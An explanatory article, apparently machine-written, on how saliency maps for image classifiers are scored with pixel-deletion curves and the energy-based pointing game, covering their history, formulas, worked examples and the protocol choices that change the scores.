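# Pixel Deletion and the Energy-Based Pointing Game as Tests of Saliency Maps

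## Saliency maps and the two properties that are scored

A saliency map is an array that gives each pixel of an image a number for its contribution to one output of a model. People often overlay the map on the photograph as a heatmap to explain why an image classifier gave its answer. Many procedures produce saliency maps, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 papers on the evaluation of explanations, that these maps can disagree about the same photograph and model. Researchers score the maps because nobody can tell by eye which of two conflicting heatmaps is right. Pixel deletion and the energy-based pointing game (EPG) are two widely used scores. They measure different properties of a map, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating a good score on one as evidence for the other.

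### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values, often 224 by 224 with three colour channels, and computes a raw number called a logit for each class. A higher logit means more evidence for the class, but logits have no fixed units. For example, a classifier with three classes might receive a photograph of a sailor in a small boat on a lake and compute logits of 4 for "boat", 2 for "person" and −1 for "aeroplane". How logits become probabilities depends on the task.

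Where each image has exactly one label, the usual choice is the softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y_c)}{\sum_k \exp(y_k)}$$

Here it gives 0.876 for the boat, 0.118 for the person and 0.006 for the aeroplane. The three probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of "boat" can fall when the logit of "person" rises, even if the logit of "boat" stays the same.

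That is a poor fit for a photograph that shows both a boat and a person. Multi-label models instead pass each logit separately through a sigmoid, $1/(1+\exp(-y_c))$, which turns the same three logits into 0.982, 0.881 and 0.269. Each number is a separate estimate of the probability that its class is present. Developers normally train softmax models with cross-entropy loss and sigmoid models with binary cross-entropy.

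Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged, so training with cross-entropy does not determine that constant. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to construct two final layers that give identical predictions and loss on every image. The same attribution method still produces clearly different saliency maps for the two. Binary cross-entropy removes the freedom because it penalises a model for raising the logits of absent classes. A saliency map explains one particular number, so a map of a logit may not be a good map of the probability computed from it.

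### Where saliency maps come from

For the lake photograph, a map of the "boat" output is a 224 by 224 grid of 50,176 numbers. A large positive value on the mast means that the mast raised the output, and a negative value on the sailor's jacket means that the jacket lowered it. The same model's map of the "person" output for this photograph is a different grid.

The procedures that produce these grids, known as attribution methods, fall into a few families.

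Gradient-based methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Input×Gradient multiplies that rate by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a straight path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network to the pixels. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to what it contributed on the forward pass. The basic form conserves the total relevance from layer to layer, so the relevances $R_p$ of all pixels sum to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

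Activation-based methods use the network's feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each learned feature responds. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class logit and adds them up. ScoreCAM instead weights each map by its measured effect on the prediction. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 by 7 as the typical grid size for a 224 by 224 input, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels when the grid is stretched to the size of the image.

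Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME and RISE, treat the model as a black box. LIME alters the image many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the importance values.

The remaining family consists of models designed so that their own computation provides the explanation. In a B-cos network, each layer scales its linear response by a power of the cosine between its weights and its input. During training, this scaling pushes the weights to align with the patterns they respond to. For any one image, the whole network is equivalent to a single linear transformation, and multiplying that transformation's weights by the pixel values gives the saliency map.

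LRP and Integrated Gradients produce maps with both positive and negative values, whereas Grad-CAM and its relatives usually set negative values to zero. Some maps are speckled at the level of single pixels, and others are smooth blobs. Both differences matter when scoring a map.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness is how accurately a saliency map reflects what the model's output depends on. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a faithful map should pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Localisation is how far the map concentrates on the annotated object of the class being explained. It compares the map only with a human annotator's drawing, not with the model. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore classify localisation scores as measures of "plausibility", or agreement with human expectations,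 and keep fidelity, their word for faithfulness, as a separate requirement.

The two coincide when the model relies on the object and on little else. A well-known pair of classifiers shows how they come apart.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that pools statistics of small image patches and feeds them to a linear decision rule. Both had to recognise the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. They performed almost equally well on boats, where average precision (a summary of how well a model ranks images that contain the class above those that do not) was 70.88% for the Fisher vector model and 77.20% for the network. On birds, the gap was 35 points. Despite the similar scores on boats, the LRP maps placed most of the relevance on the boat for the network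 and on the water below it for the Fisher vector model.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, extended the comparison by giving both models a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The network still drew positive evidence from the wreck's outline, but the Fisher vector model predicted "aeroplane". In several photographs of boats at sea, the Fisher vector model's maps even assigned negative relevance to the boats, because they covered water.

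A faithful map of this classifier therefore highlights water and localises the boat badly. A map that covered only the hull and sails would localise the boat well but mislead readers about the model.

Most of the evidence that the classifier depends on water consists of LRP maps, and it would be circular to prove a map faithful by looking at the map. Bach and colleagues did check the method on the Fisher vector model by replacing regions with noise, and the output fell faster when they followed the LRP ranking than when they chose regions at random. That check is a form of the deletion test. The shipwreck is independent evidence, but it is only one photograph. The same classifier's handling of horses is stronger evidence. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carry a copyright watermark near the bottom edge, and the LRP maps put most of the relevance there. When Lapuschkin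 and colleagues edited the watermark out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier classified it as a horse. By contrast, the network's prediction hardly changed when the watermark was removed.

Neural networks can also rely on features outside the object. By automatically grouping heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their network identified aeroplanes partly by the strips of padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders, which were mostly plain blue in aeroplane images. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The network also relied heavily on surroundings to identify chairs, sofas and dining tables, which tend to appear together in cluttered rooms.

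To measure how much a classifier uses an object's surroundings, Bach and colleagues divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. They took a high ratio to mean that the classifier uses a lot of context. The EPG makes nearly the same comparison, but its users treat the result as a measure of the map's quality. The ratio describes the classifier only if the map is faithful, and a localisation score describes the map's quality only if the classifier relies on the object.

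Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with a picture of a bird. A heatmap that covers the bird may come from a sound model and a faithful method, or from a flawed model and a method that hides the flaw. A heatmap on the background may accurately reflect a flawed model or misrepresent a sound one. Neither visual inspection nor a score that automates it can distinguish these cases.

In a more recent example, Poolpol and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In malignant cases, most of the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the lesion, but their results on removal tests differed substantially. Highlighting the lesion therefore did not guarantee a good faithfulness score. The study covered one task and one model, which was only 57% accurate over three classes, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other settings.

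### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has the correct saliency map for an ordinary photograph, so maps can't be scored by comparing them with it. Domeniconi and colleagues call such a ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined", because it depends on the model, and nobody knows in advance how a trained model will behave. Two classifiers can give a photograph of a lake the same label for different reasons, in which case the photograph has two correct maps, one for each classifier.

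Outlining the object does not show which pixels the model uses. Some bird species, for example, may appear in a dataset only in front of trees, and a model trained on it may use the trees as well as the bird. An expert's judgement has the same problem. In another example from Domeniconi and colleagues, every x-ray with a tumour in the training set has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on these images learns the cross, so a good map highlights it, but a radiologist who expects to see the tumour highlighted rates the map as bad.

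Every weight of the network can be inspected, and the weights determine the output for any input, but they don't determine how to divide the credit among 50,176 pixels that act together. Suppose the hull alone would be enough for the label "boat", and so would the sail. Removing either one then changes little, and whether each deserves full credit, half or none depends on how credit is defined. Different attribution methods define it differently.

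Researchers can work around the gap in two ways. They can construct artificial images in which only one region carries information about the class, which gives them something close to a known answer, but these images are not natural photographs. On real photographs they need indirect scores, which test for an effect that a good map should produce or for something it should resemble. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, the two largest groups of metrics are comparisons with annotated or synthetic data, with 119 references, and tests that use the map to alter the input, with 75.

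### The three datasets

Much of the published evidence on the two scores comes from three collections of photographs.

The version of ImageNet that most classifiers use has 1,000 classes and one label per image. Its validation set contains 50,000 images, 50 per class, with bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators draw around an object. The single label suits softmax models, although many of the photographs show more than the labelled object.

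PASCAL VOC 2007 is much smaller. It has 9,963 images, of which 4,952 form the test set, and 20 classes of people, animals, vehicles and household objects. An image can have several labels, with a bounding box for each instance. The labels also tend to occur together. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, "person" appears in almost a third of boat images. If a map for "boat" also highlights the crew, the method may be at fault, or the map may correctly show that the model learned to associate people with boats.

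MS COCO 2014 has 80 classes and a validation set of 40,504 images, mostly everyday scenes with several objects, many of them small. Small objects are hard to localise with a map that began as a 7 by 7 grid. VOC and COCO require multi-label classifiers, and Gairola and colleagues use the EPG as their localisation score on both. They also report it on ImageNet, where the validation set includes the boxes it needs.

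Pixel deletion is meant to test faithfulness. It removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and tracks the model's output for the explained class. The EPG, which is meant to test localisation, is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls inside the bounding boxes of that class.

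## How a pixel-deletion curve is computed

The deletion test needs a trained classifier, an image, one class and a saliency map for that class. A researcher then takes six steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their value in the map, from highest to lowest.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its score for the class.
3. Overwrite the first batch of pixels in the ranking with a replacement value, such as grey.
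4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record its score for the same class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next batch, leaving the earlier batches overwritten, until no original pixels remain or the removed share reaches a chosen limit.
6. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

The ranking stays fixed throughout, because nobody recomputes the map on the altered images. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ of $n$ equal batches and $f$ for the score of the class. Joining the recorded scores with straight lines gives the area

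$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)})+f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

If the score is a probability, the area under the curve lies between 0 and 1. Removing the pixels that the classifier depends on should make the score fall early, so a smaller area suggests a better map.

Suppose the lake photograph consists of four equal regions, and a map of the "boat" output ranks the hull first, then the sail, the water and the sky. The classifier gives the intact photograph a "boat" probability of 0.90. Deleting the regions one at a time in that order lowers the probability to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and finally 0.05. The area under the curve through these five points is about 0.32.

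### From pixel flipping to deletion AUC

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the test in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, the paper that also introduced LRP. They checked their maps on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is either black or white, so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying its value by −1.

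The average prediction for the true digit fell fast when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first, and much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. They also computed maps for a wrong digit and flipped the pixels with the most negative relevance, which were the strongest evidence against that digit. At some intermediate fractions of flipped pixels, the network then classified threes as eights.

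Some of the highest-ranked pixels lay on the blank background. For example, the gaps on the left side of a three distinguish it from an eight, and flipping its top-ranked pixels turned it into an eight. Bach and colleagues therefore decided against scoring their maps by how well they matched the digit's outline. They described the flipping analysis as "semi-quantitative" and compared whole curves instead of areas. For ImageNet they showed maps from a ready-made network but no curves, and they warned that photographs need other ways of hiding pixels. Covering pixels with a grey box works well for a flower but not for a grey road or a koala's fur.

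Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. (Many papers cite the journal version of 2017.) They removed square patches instead of single pixels and filled them with random colours. If $r_k$ is the $k$-th location in the ranking and $g$ is the function that overwrites the patch there, the altered images follow from

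$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

They called this order "most relevant first" and summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

$L$ is the number of patches removed, and the angle brackets mean the average over all images. The AOPC measures how much the score drops, so a good map has a large AOPC. For a single image, it equals the starting score minus the mean of all recorded scores. In the four-region example, the mean is 0.35, so the AOPC is 0.55. The mean is slightly higher than the area of 0.32 because the first and last points count only half as much in the area. With many small steps, this difference almost disappears.

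On ImageNet, Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images and a standard convolutional network, and tracked the class the network predicted. Each patch measured 9 by 9 pixels and covered 0.157% of the image. They removed only 100 patches from each image, or 15.7% of its area, because they cared about the order of only the most relevant regions. Since the fill was random, they repeated each deletion sequence ten times. Testing one attribution method therefore took about five million classifier runs.

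*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the version that uses the names "deletion" and "insertion" and reports an AUC. Its deletion test sets the next $N$ pixels to zero at each step until the whole image is zero. RISE also produces its maps by zeroing pixels. It masks the image at random thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. The method and the test therefore remove pixels in much the same way, although RISE's masks have soft edges.

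The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area under the curve. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur because sharp-edged pieces on a plain background can create false evidence, as when an oval piece might look like a balloon. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

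The RISE paper reports deletion and insertion results on the ImageNet validation set for two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, using the probability of the top predicted class. Its algorithm takes $N$, the number of pixels changed per step, as an input, but the paper does not give the value used. For *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues ran the released RISE code with 448 pixels per step, which divides a 224 by 224 image into 112 steps. They used sets of 2,000 ImageNet validation images and excluded any image with more than one bounding box or with a box covering over half the picture. They also started insertion from a uniform grey image instead of a blurred one.

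| Study | Images | Removed first | Step | Replacement | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | MNIST digits | Most relevant, with near-zero pixels as a comparison | Single pixels, in batches of 1% in the published examples | Value times −1 | Fast fall |
| Samek and colleagues | 5,040 from ImageNet | Most relevant | One 9 by 9 patch, 100 steps | Random colours | High AOPC |
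| Petsiuk and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | Most relevant | Not stated | Zero | Low AUC |
| Nourelahi and colleagues | 2,000 from ImageNet | Most relevant | 448 pixels | Zero (grey) | Low AUC |
| Gairola and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | Least relevant | Not stated | Not stated | Slow decline |

### Two opposite tests with one name

The last row of the table describes the reverse test. Gairola and colleagues also call their test "pixel deletion", but they remove the least important pixels first. Those pixels should hardly matter, so with a good map the classifier's confidence stays high for as long as possible. They cite Samek and colleagues for the test, but the main experiments in that work remove the most important pixels first.

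In the four-region example, least-relevant-first deletion removes the sky, then the water, the sail and the hull. Suppose the "boat" probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80, 0.55 and finally 0.05. The area under the curve is about 0.68, compared with 0.32 for most-relevant-first deletion with the same map and classifier. A reader who applied the "lower is better" rule of RISE to curves like those in *How to Probe* would rank the maps in reverse order.

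In an appendix, Samek and colleagues used the least-relevant-first order too, and combined the two curves into the area between perturbation curves (ABPC). They used the ABPC mainly to compare ways of filling removed patches. It is the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first scores, and a good map makes it large. In the example, the gaps are 0, 0.38, 0.60, 0.45 and 0, so the ABPC is 0.29.

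Least-relevant-first removal is the reverse of insertion if both tests use the same replacement value and cover the whole image. Removing everything except the hull, for instance, produces the same picture as restoring the hull to an empty image. The classifier therefore scores the same pictures in both tests, and the areas under the two curves are equal. In the example, the insertion scores are 0.05, 0.55, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, which again give an area of 0.68. The equality does not hold under the original RISE settings, because deletion ends with a uniform image and insertion begins with a blurred one.

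Two maps can score the same under one removal order and differently under the other. Suppose either the hull or the sail alone is enough for a "boat" probability of 0.90, and removing both drops it to 0.05. One map ranks the hull and sail first. Another ranks the hull first but puts the sail last, below the water and sky. Under least-relevant-first removal, both maps score 0.79, because the hull is the last region to go and keeps the probability at 0.90 until then. Under most-relevant-first removal, the map that ranks both parts first scores 0.37, while the map that ranks the sail last scores 0.79.

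If the classifier instead needs both the hull and the sail, removing the hull first ruins the prediction whatever is removed next, so both maps get a most-relevant-first area of 0.16. The maps differ only under least-relevant-first removal, where the one that ranks the sail last gets an area of 0.16 and the better one gets 0.58. Least-relevant-first removal tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough for the prediction, while most-relevant-first removal tests whether the classifier can do without them.

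*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduced a black-box attribution method and varied the coarseness of its maps on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Sharper maps did better on deletion, while more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper attributes the insertion result to spread-out maps restoring more secondary evidence early on.

The same paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image far from anything natural. Over a full run, both tests pass through every stage between the photograph and the empty image, so the starting point matters only if the early steps affect the score most. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) states that the first few steps largely determine both scores. Those steps stay close to the photograph in deletion and close to the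 empty image in insertion.

"Least relevant" is ambiguous when a map has negative values. Sorting by signed value removes the most negative pixels first. If the map gives the sailor's jacket negative values for "boat", removing the jacket may raise the score above its starting level. Sorting by distance from zero, as Bach and colleagues did in their slow-decline comparison, removes the pixels closest to zero first and the jacket later.

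### Why only the ranking matters

The saliency map's values serve only to sort the pixels in the first step. That order determines every altered image, and so the classifier's score for each one. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order therefore have the same curve.

One map might give the hull, sail, water and sky the values 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, where the last three differ by too little to show after rounding. Another might give them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. The first map would look like a single bright spot and the second like an even wash of colour, but both have the same deletion AUC, 0.32. The test does not measure whether the hull should get almost all the credit or just over a quarter of it.

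More generally, applying any strictly increasing function $h$ to every pixel's value leaves the ranking unchanged, because $h(a) > h(b)$ exactly when $a > b$. Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number and taking exponentials therefore all preserve the ranking. Taking absolute values does not, because it moves strongly negative pixels to the top. Setting negative values to zero does not either, because it erases the order among them.

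The guarantee applies to whatever units the test removes. If those units are patches ranked by the sum of their pixel values, a change that preserves the order of pixels can still reorder the patches. For example, if one patch has pixel values 9 and 1 and another has 6 and 6, their sums are 10 and 12, so the second patch is removed first. Squaring every value changes the sums to 82 and 72, so the first patch is removed first instead. Combining the three colour channels into one number per pixel raises the same issue. Samek and colleagues summed the channels for LRP but used a norm, which discards the sign, for gradient maps.

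Step size makes the test coarser still. Pixels in the same batch disappear together, so their order within the batch has no effect.

Pixels with equal values need a separate ordering rule. Samek and colleagues rank one location before another exactly when the first has the higher value, which leaves tied pixels without an order. Ties are common, since Grad-CAM maps can contain large areas of exact zeros, and LIME gives every pixel in a segment of the image the same value.

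Unless the paper specifies a rule for ties, the sorting routine determines the order in which pixels with equal saliency are removed. A stable sort keeps tied pixels in their storage order, usually row by row from the top left. The test then removes a tied area from the top down, or from the bottom up if the code sorts in ascending order and reverses the list. The zeros of a Grad-CAM map are removed last in most-relevant-first order, when the score has usually fallen already, but first in least-relevant-first order. In the latter case, if 60% of the map is zero and no values are negative, the tie rule alone determines the removal order for the first 60% of the curve. Shuffling tied pixels and averaging several runs avoids this dependence on position, as does removing all tied pixels in one step.

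### Settings that change the number

A deletion score means little without the settings behind it. To make a result reproducible, authors have to report:

- the removal order, and whether they sort by signed or absolute value
- the units they remove (pixels, patches, segments or the tokens of a vision transformer) and how they score each unit
- the number of units per step, and the fraction of the image at which they stop
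- the replacement value
- the recorded output, such as a logit, a softmax or sigmoid probability, or accuracy
- the class they follow, which may be the predicted class or the annotated one
- any normalisation of the scores, and how they compute the area
- the rule for ties
- which images they include, and how many times they repeat a random fill.

The stopping point can change the score considerably. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), researchers usually remove every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. In the four-region example, the average height of the most-relevant-first curve is 0.32 over the full range and 0.53 over the first half. Both values are correct, but they are not comparable because they cover different ranges.

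A replacement value of zero can mean grey or black. Most ImageNet classifiers take images from which software has already subtracted an average colour. In those images, zero stands for that average, and Nourelahi and colleagues accordingly describe their zero pixels as grey. Before the subtraction, zero is black, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) filled deleted pixels with black. The choice matters because the filled images may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike any in the classifier's training data.

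The choice of output to record matters most when a picture contains something besides the explained class. Suppose the test removes the sailor from the lake photograph, and the "person" logit drops from 2 to −1 while the other logits stay the same. The softmax probability of "boat" rises from 0.876 to 0.987, but the "boat" logit and its sigmoid probability don't change. However, areas under logit curves are hard to compare between models because logits have no fixed units.

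The choice between the predicted and the annotated class matters only when the classifier is wrong. If it mistakes the boat for an aeroplane, the "aeroplane" curve starts high and shows what caused the mistake. The "boat" curve starts low and can't fall much, so its area is small whatever the map looks like. Samek et al. and Petsiuk et al. used the predicted class, which avoids this problem and means the test needs no labels.

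A low starting score can make a whole model look better in the same way. If a second classifier's scores were exactly half those in the four-region example, its area would be 0.16 instead of 0.32, even with the same map. Dividing each curve by its starting score would give both classifiers an area of 0.35.

Nourelahi and colleagues found a real case of this when they compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to fool them. On images it classified correctly, the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.56 for the adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained networks consistently scored better on deletion, while the ordinary ones scored better on insertion. They concluded that both scores depend strongly on the model's confidence.

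When researchers compare attribution methods on a single classifier, every curve for a given image starts at the same height, so the problem largely disappears. It returns when they compare classifiers that may start at different confidences, such as the softmax and sigmoid models that Gairola and colleagues compare. Another option is to subtract a control. Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC relative to a random ordering of the patches, which shows how much a map improves on random removal.

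### Images with several classes

The procedure is not limited to ImageNet, but VOC and COCO require a few more decisions. The lake photograph needs separate curves for "boat" and "person", and each should plot the logit or sigmoid probability of its own class.

Researchers then have to decide which classes to include. If they include every annotated class, they also include objects that the classifier missed, whose curves start at a low score. Including only the classes that the classifier detects avoids those curves, but each classifier is then tested on its own set of cases. Researchers also have to decide how to average the curves, because a plain average gives common classes such as "person" more weight than rare ones.

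Several objects of the same class can also keep a curve high. If a harbour scene shows three boats, the classifier's confidence in "boat" may stay high until the last one is deleted. A map that highlights only the most prominent boat then gets a poor most-relevant-first score, even if that boat alone would have been enough for the prediction.

Images with small objects need small deletion steps. Gairola and colleagues resize COCO images to 448 by 448 pixels, so an object that covers 1% of the image occupies about 2,000 of roughly 200,000 pixels. A single 1% step could remove the whole object, and the curve would then not show how the map ranked the object's parts.

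Neither of the two papers that differ over the removal order reports deletion curves for the multi-label collections VOC and COCO. Petsiuk and colleagues computed deletion and insertion only on ImageNet and used VOC and COCO for the pointing game, a localisation test that checks whether the map's highest point lies inside the object's box. Gairola and colleagues also plotted deletion curves only for ImageNet. There seems to be no published count of how often researchers run deletion on VOC and COCO. They have done so in a related form at least once, in the noise-replacement check on the Fisher vector classifier of boats and horses.

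An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes, so there is no single class probability to track as pixels are deleted. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) instead picks one detection and measures how similar the detector's output remains to it. In a photo of a harbour, the curve then follows one particular boat rather than the class "boat", so the other boats don't keep the score high after that boat is deleted.

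## How the energy-based pointing game is computed

The EPG extends an older localisation test, the pointing game, which uses only the highest pixel of the map.

### The original pointing game

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare their own attribution method with existing ones. They took a class that annotators had marked in a photograph, computed the map for that class and found the map's highest point. If the point lay on any annotated object of the class, they counted a hit, and otherwise a miss. The score for each class is

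$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

and the overall score is the plain mean over classes, so a rare class counts as much as "person". Since the annotation supplies the class, a map can score a hit even if the classifier would not have recognised the object. Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare only how well the maps select a location.

They ran the test on the VOC 2007 test set, with boxes as targets, and on the COCO validation set, with segmentation masks that follow the object's outline pixel by pixel. To allow for differences between maps, they blurred the speckled maps of LRP and two gradient-based methods, which helped those methods slightly. They also widened every target by 15 pixels because some of the other maps were only 7 pixels across.

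Large objects are easy to hit. Always pointing at the centre of the image, without using a saliency map, scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported a second score on difficult images, where the class covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present. On these images, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% on VOC and 19.4% on COCO.

A hit depends only on the map's highest pixel. Suppose two maps for "boat" both have their highest pixel on the hull, but one has almost all its value on the boat and the other has most of its value on the lake and the sky. Both count as hits. If a pixel on the water were slightly higher than the one on the hull, the second map would count as a miss, although it would be nearly the same map.

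*G-CAME* (2023), which proposes an attribution method for object detectors, gives an example of a method that scores many hits even though most of its maps' value lies outside the correct box. With D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, the highest pixel lay inside the box in 86% of cases, but only 18.4% of the map's total value did. G-CAME's own maps scored 98% and more than 65%, so the two methods differ much more in the share of value inside the box than in hits.

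One remedy is to test more than one pixel. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) extends the pointing game to all pixels above a threshold, set so that these pixels hold a chosen share of the map's total. Guided Grad-CAM, an older method, did better than the paper's own method when the share was below 67%, and worse when it was 67% or higher.

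### From one pixel to a share of the map

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoided the threshold by using every value in the map. They called the sum of the values the map's "energy". To compute the score, they multiplied the map by a mask that is 1 inside the object's box and 0 outside, summed the result, and divided that sum by the map's total energy.

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, gave a version that also covers maps with negative values and images with several objects of a class. Let $A_p$ be the map's value at pixel $p$, and let $A_p^+ = \max(A_p, 0)$ be its positive part. Let $M_p$ be 1 if the pixel lies in at least one box of the explained class, and 0 otherwise. Then

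$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_p M_p\,A_p^+}{\sum_p A_p^+}$$

Suppose an image has 100 pixels and a 30-pixel box, and its saliency map has no negative values and sums to 6 inside the box and 2 outside. The map's EPG is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, which many papers print as 75%.

Multiplying the whole map by a positive number changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the EPG does not depend on the map's scale. The EPG also does not measure how much of the object the map covers, so a map with all its positive value on one pixel of the mast gets the maximum score of 1.

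In this respect the EPG differs from intersection over union (IoU), a localisation score that Rao and colleagues report beside it. To compute IoU, they keep the region of the map above a threshold, which they choose using separate images. They then divide the area where this region and the boxes overlap by the total area they cover. The single pixel on the mast would score very badly on IoU. But IoU treats a pixel just above the threshold the same as the map's highest pixel, whereas the EPG weights each pixel by its value.

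Arras and colleagues use nearly the same ratio as the EPG and call it "relevance mass accuracy". It is the relevance inside a ground-truth mask divided by the relevance in the whole image. The main difference is that their masks come from computer-generated scenes with exact object outlines. They also use "relevance rank accuracy", which is the fraction of the K top-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask.

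### From a raw map to a score

The formula is short, but a researcher has to make several choices before and after applying it.

Clipping negative values to zero keeps the score between 0 and 1. If a map's values add up to +6 inside the box and are all negative outside it, adding up to −2, the score is 6/(6 − 2) = 1.5 without clipping and 1 with it. Wang and colleagues' formula has no clipping step, but their Score-CAM maps contain no negative values, so both formulas give the same score on them. The scores can differ greatly on Integrated Gradients or LRP maps.

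Clipping also discards information. The EPG is the same whether a map for "boat" gives the sailor strongly negative values or zeros. A map that is negative almost everywhere can score 1 if its only positive pixel lies in the box. Some methods produce a separate value for each colour channel, and the result can then depend on whether the channels are added before or after clipping. A pixel with +0.3 in red and −0.3 in green becomes 0 if the channels are added first, but 0.3 if they are clipped first.

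Coarse maps must be enlarged to the size of the image. Rao and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. This moves some of the attribution across the edges of the bounding box, and the effect is largest for small objects.

For example, suppose a 7 by 7 map of a 224 by 224 image has all its value in one cell away from the border, and the object's box coincides with that cell's block of 32 by 32 pixels. Copying the cell's value to every pixel of the block would give an EPG of 1. Bilinear interpolation instead produces a tent-shaped peak that slopes down to zero 32 pixels from the centre of the cell. Three quarters of the tent's weight lies within the box horizontally, and three quarters vertically, so the EPG is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, even though no other map on that grid could be better placed.

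Maps computed at full resolution do not have this handicap, so comparing Grad-CAM at the last layer with Input×Gradient at the pixels partly compares two resolutions. Rao and colleagues compute each attribution method at the same set of layers to separate the effect of the method from that of the resolution. The EPG has no equivalent of the pointing game's 15-pixel margin.

The mask is the union of all boxes of the class, so a pixel where two boats' boxes overlap counts once. If the software resizes or crops the photograph before classification, it has to transform the boxes in the same way. Boxes of different classes can also overlap. In the lake photograph, the sailor is inside the boat's box, so a map for "boat" that highlights only the sailor would still get a high EPG.

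The score for a set of maps is usually the mean of their individual ratios. Adding up the energy of all maps before dividing would give a different result. Suppose one map has 9 of its 10 units of energy inside the box and another has 0.1 of its 1 unit inside. The mean of the two ratios is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 9.1/11, or 0.83, because the first map has ten times as much energy, which may only reflect a larger logit.

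When images contain several classes, the mean score can be the average of all maps' scores or the average of the class means. If 300 maps for "person" average 0.50 and 100 maps for "boat" average 0.70, the mean over maps is 0.55 and the mean over classes is 0.60.

A map with no positive values has no EPG, because the formula divides zero by zero. This can happen with Grad-CAM when the evidence for the class is negative everywhere. A researcher can then skip the map, score it as 0, or give it the score of an uninformative map.

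Skipping empty maps favours methods that produce many of them. If 100 out of 1,000 maps are empty and the rest average 0.60, skipping the empty ones leaves the score at 0.60, while counting them as 0 lowers it to 0.54. Programmers often add a tiny constant to a denominator to prevent a division error. In an EPG script, this gives empty maps a score of 0, whether or not the paper mentions it.

### Protocols on ImageNet, VOC and COCO

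In many ImageNet validation images, the object fills most of the frame, so almost any map of such an image has a high EPG. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded images in which the object occupies more than half of the picture. They also kept only images with a single box for the target class, then drew 500 of the remaining images at random.

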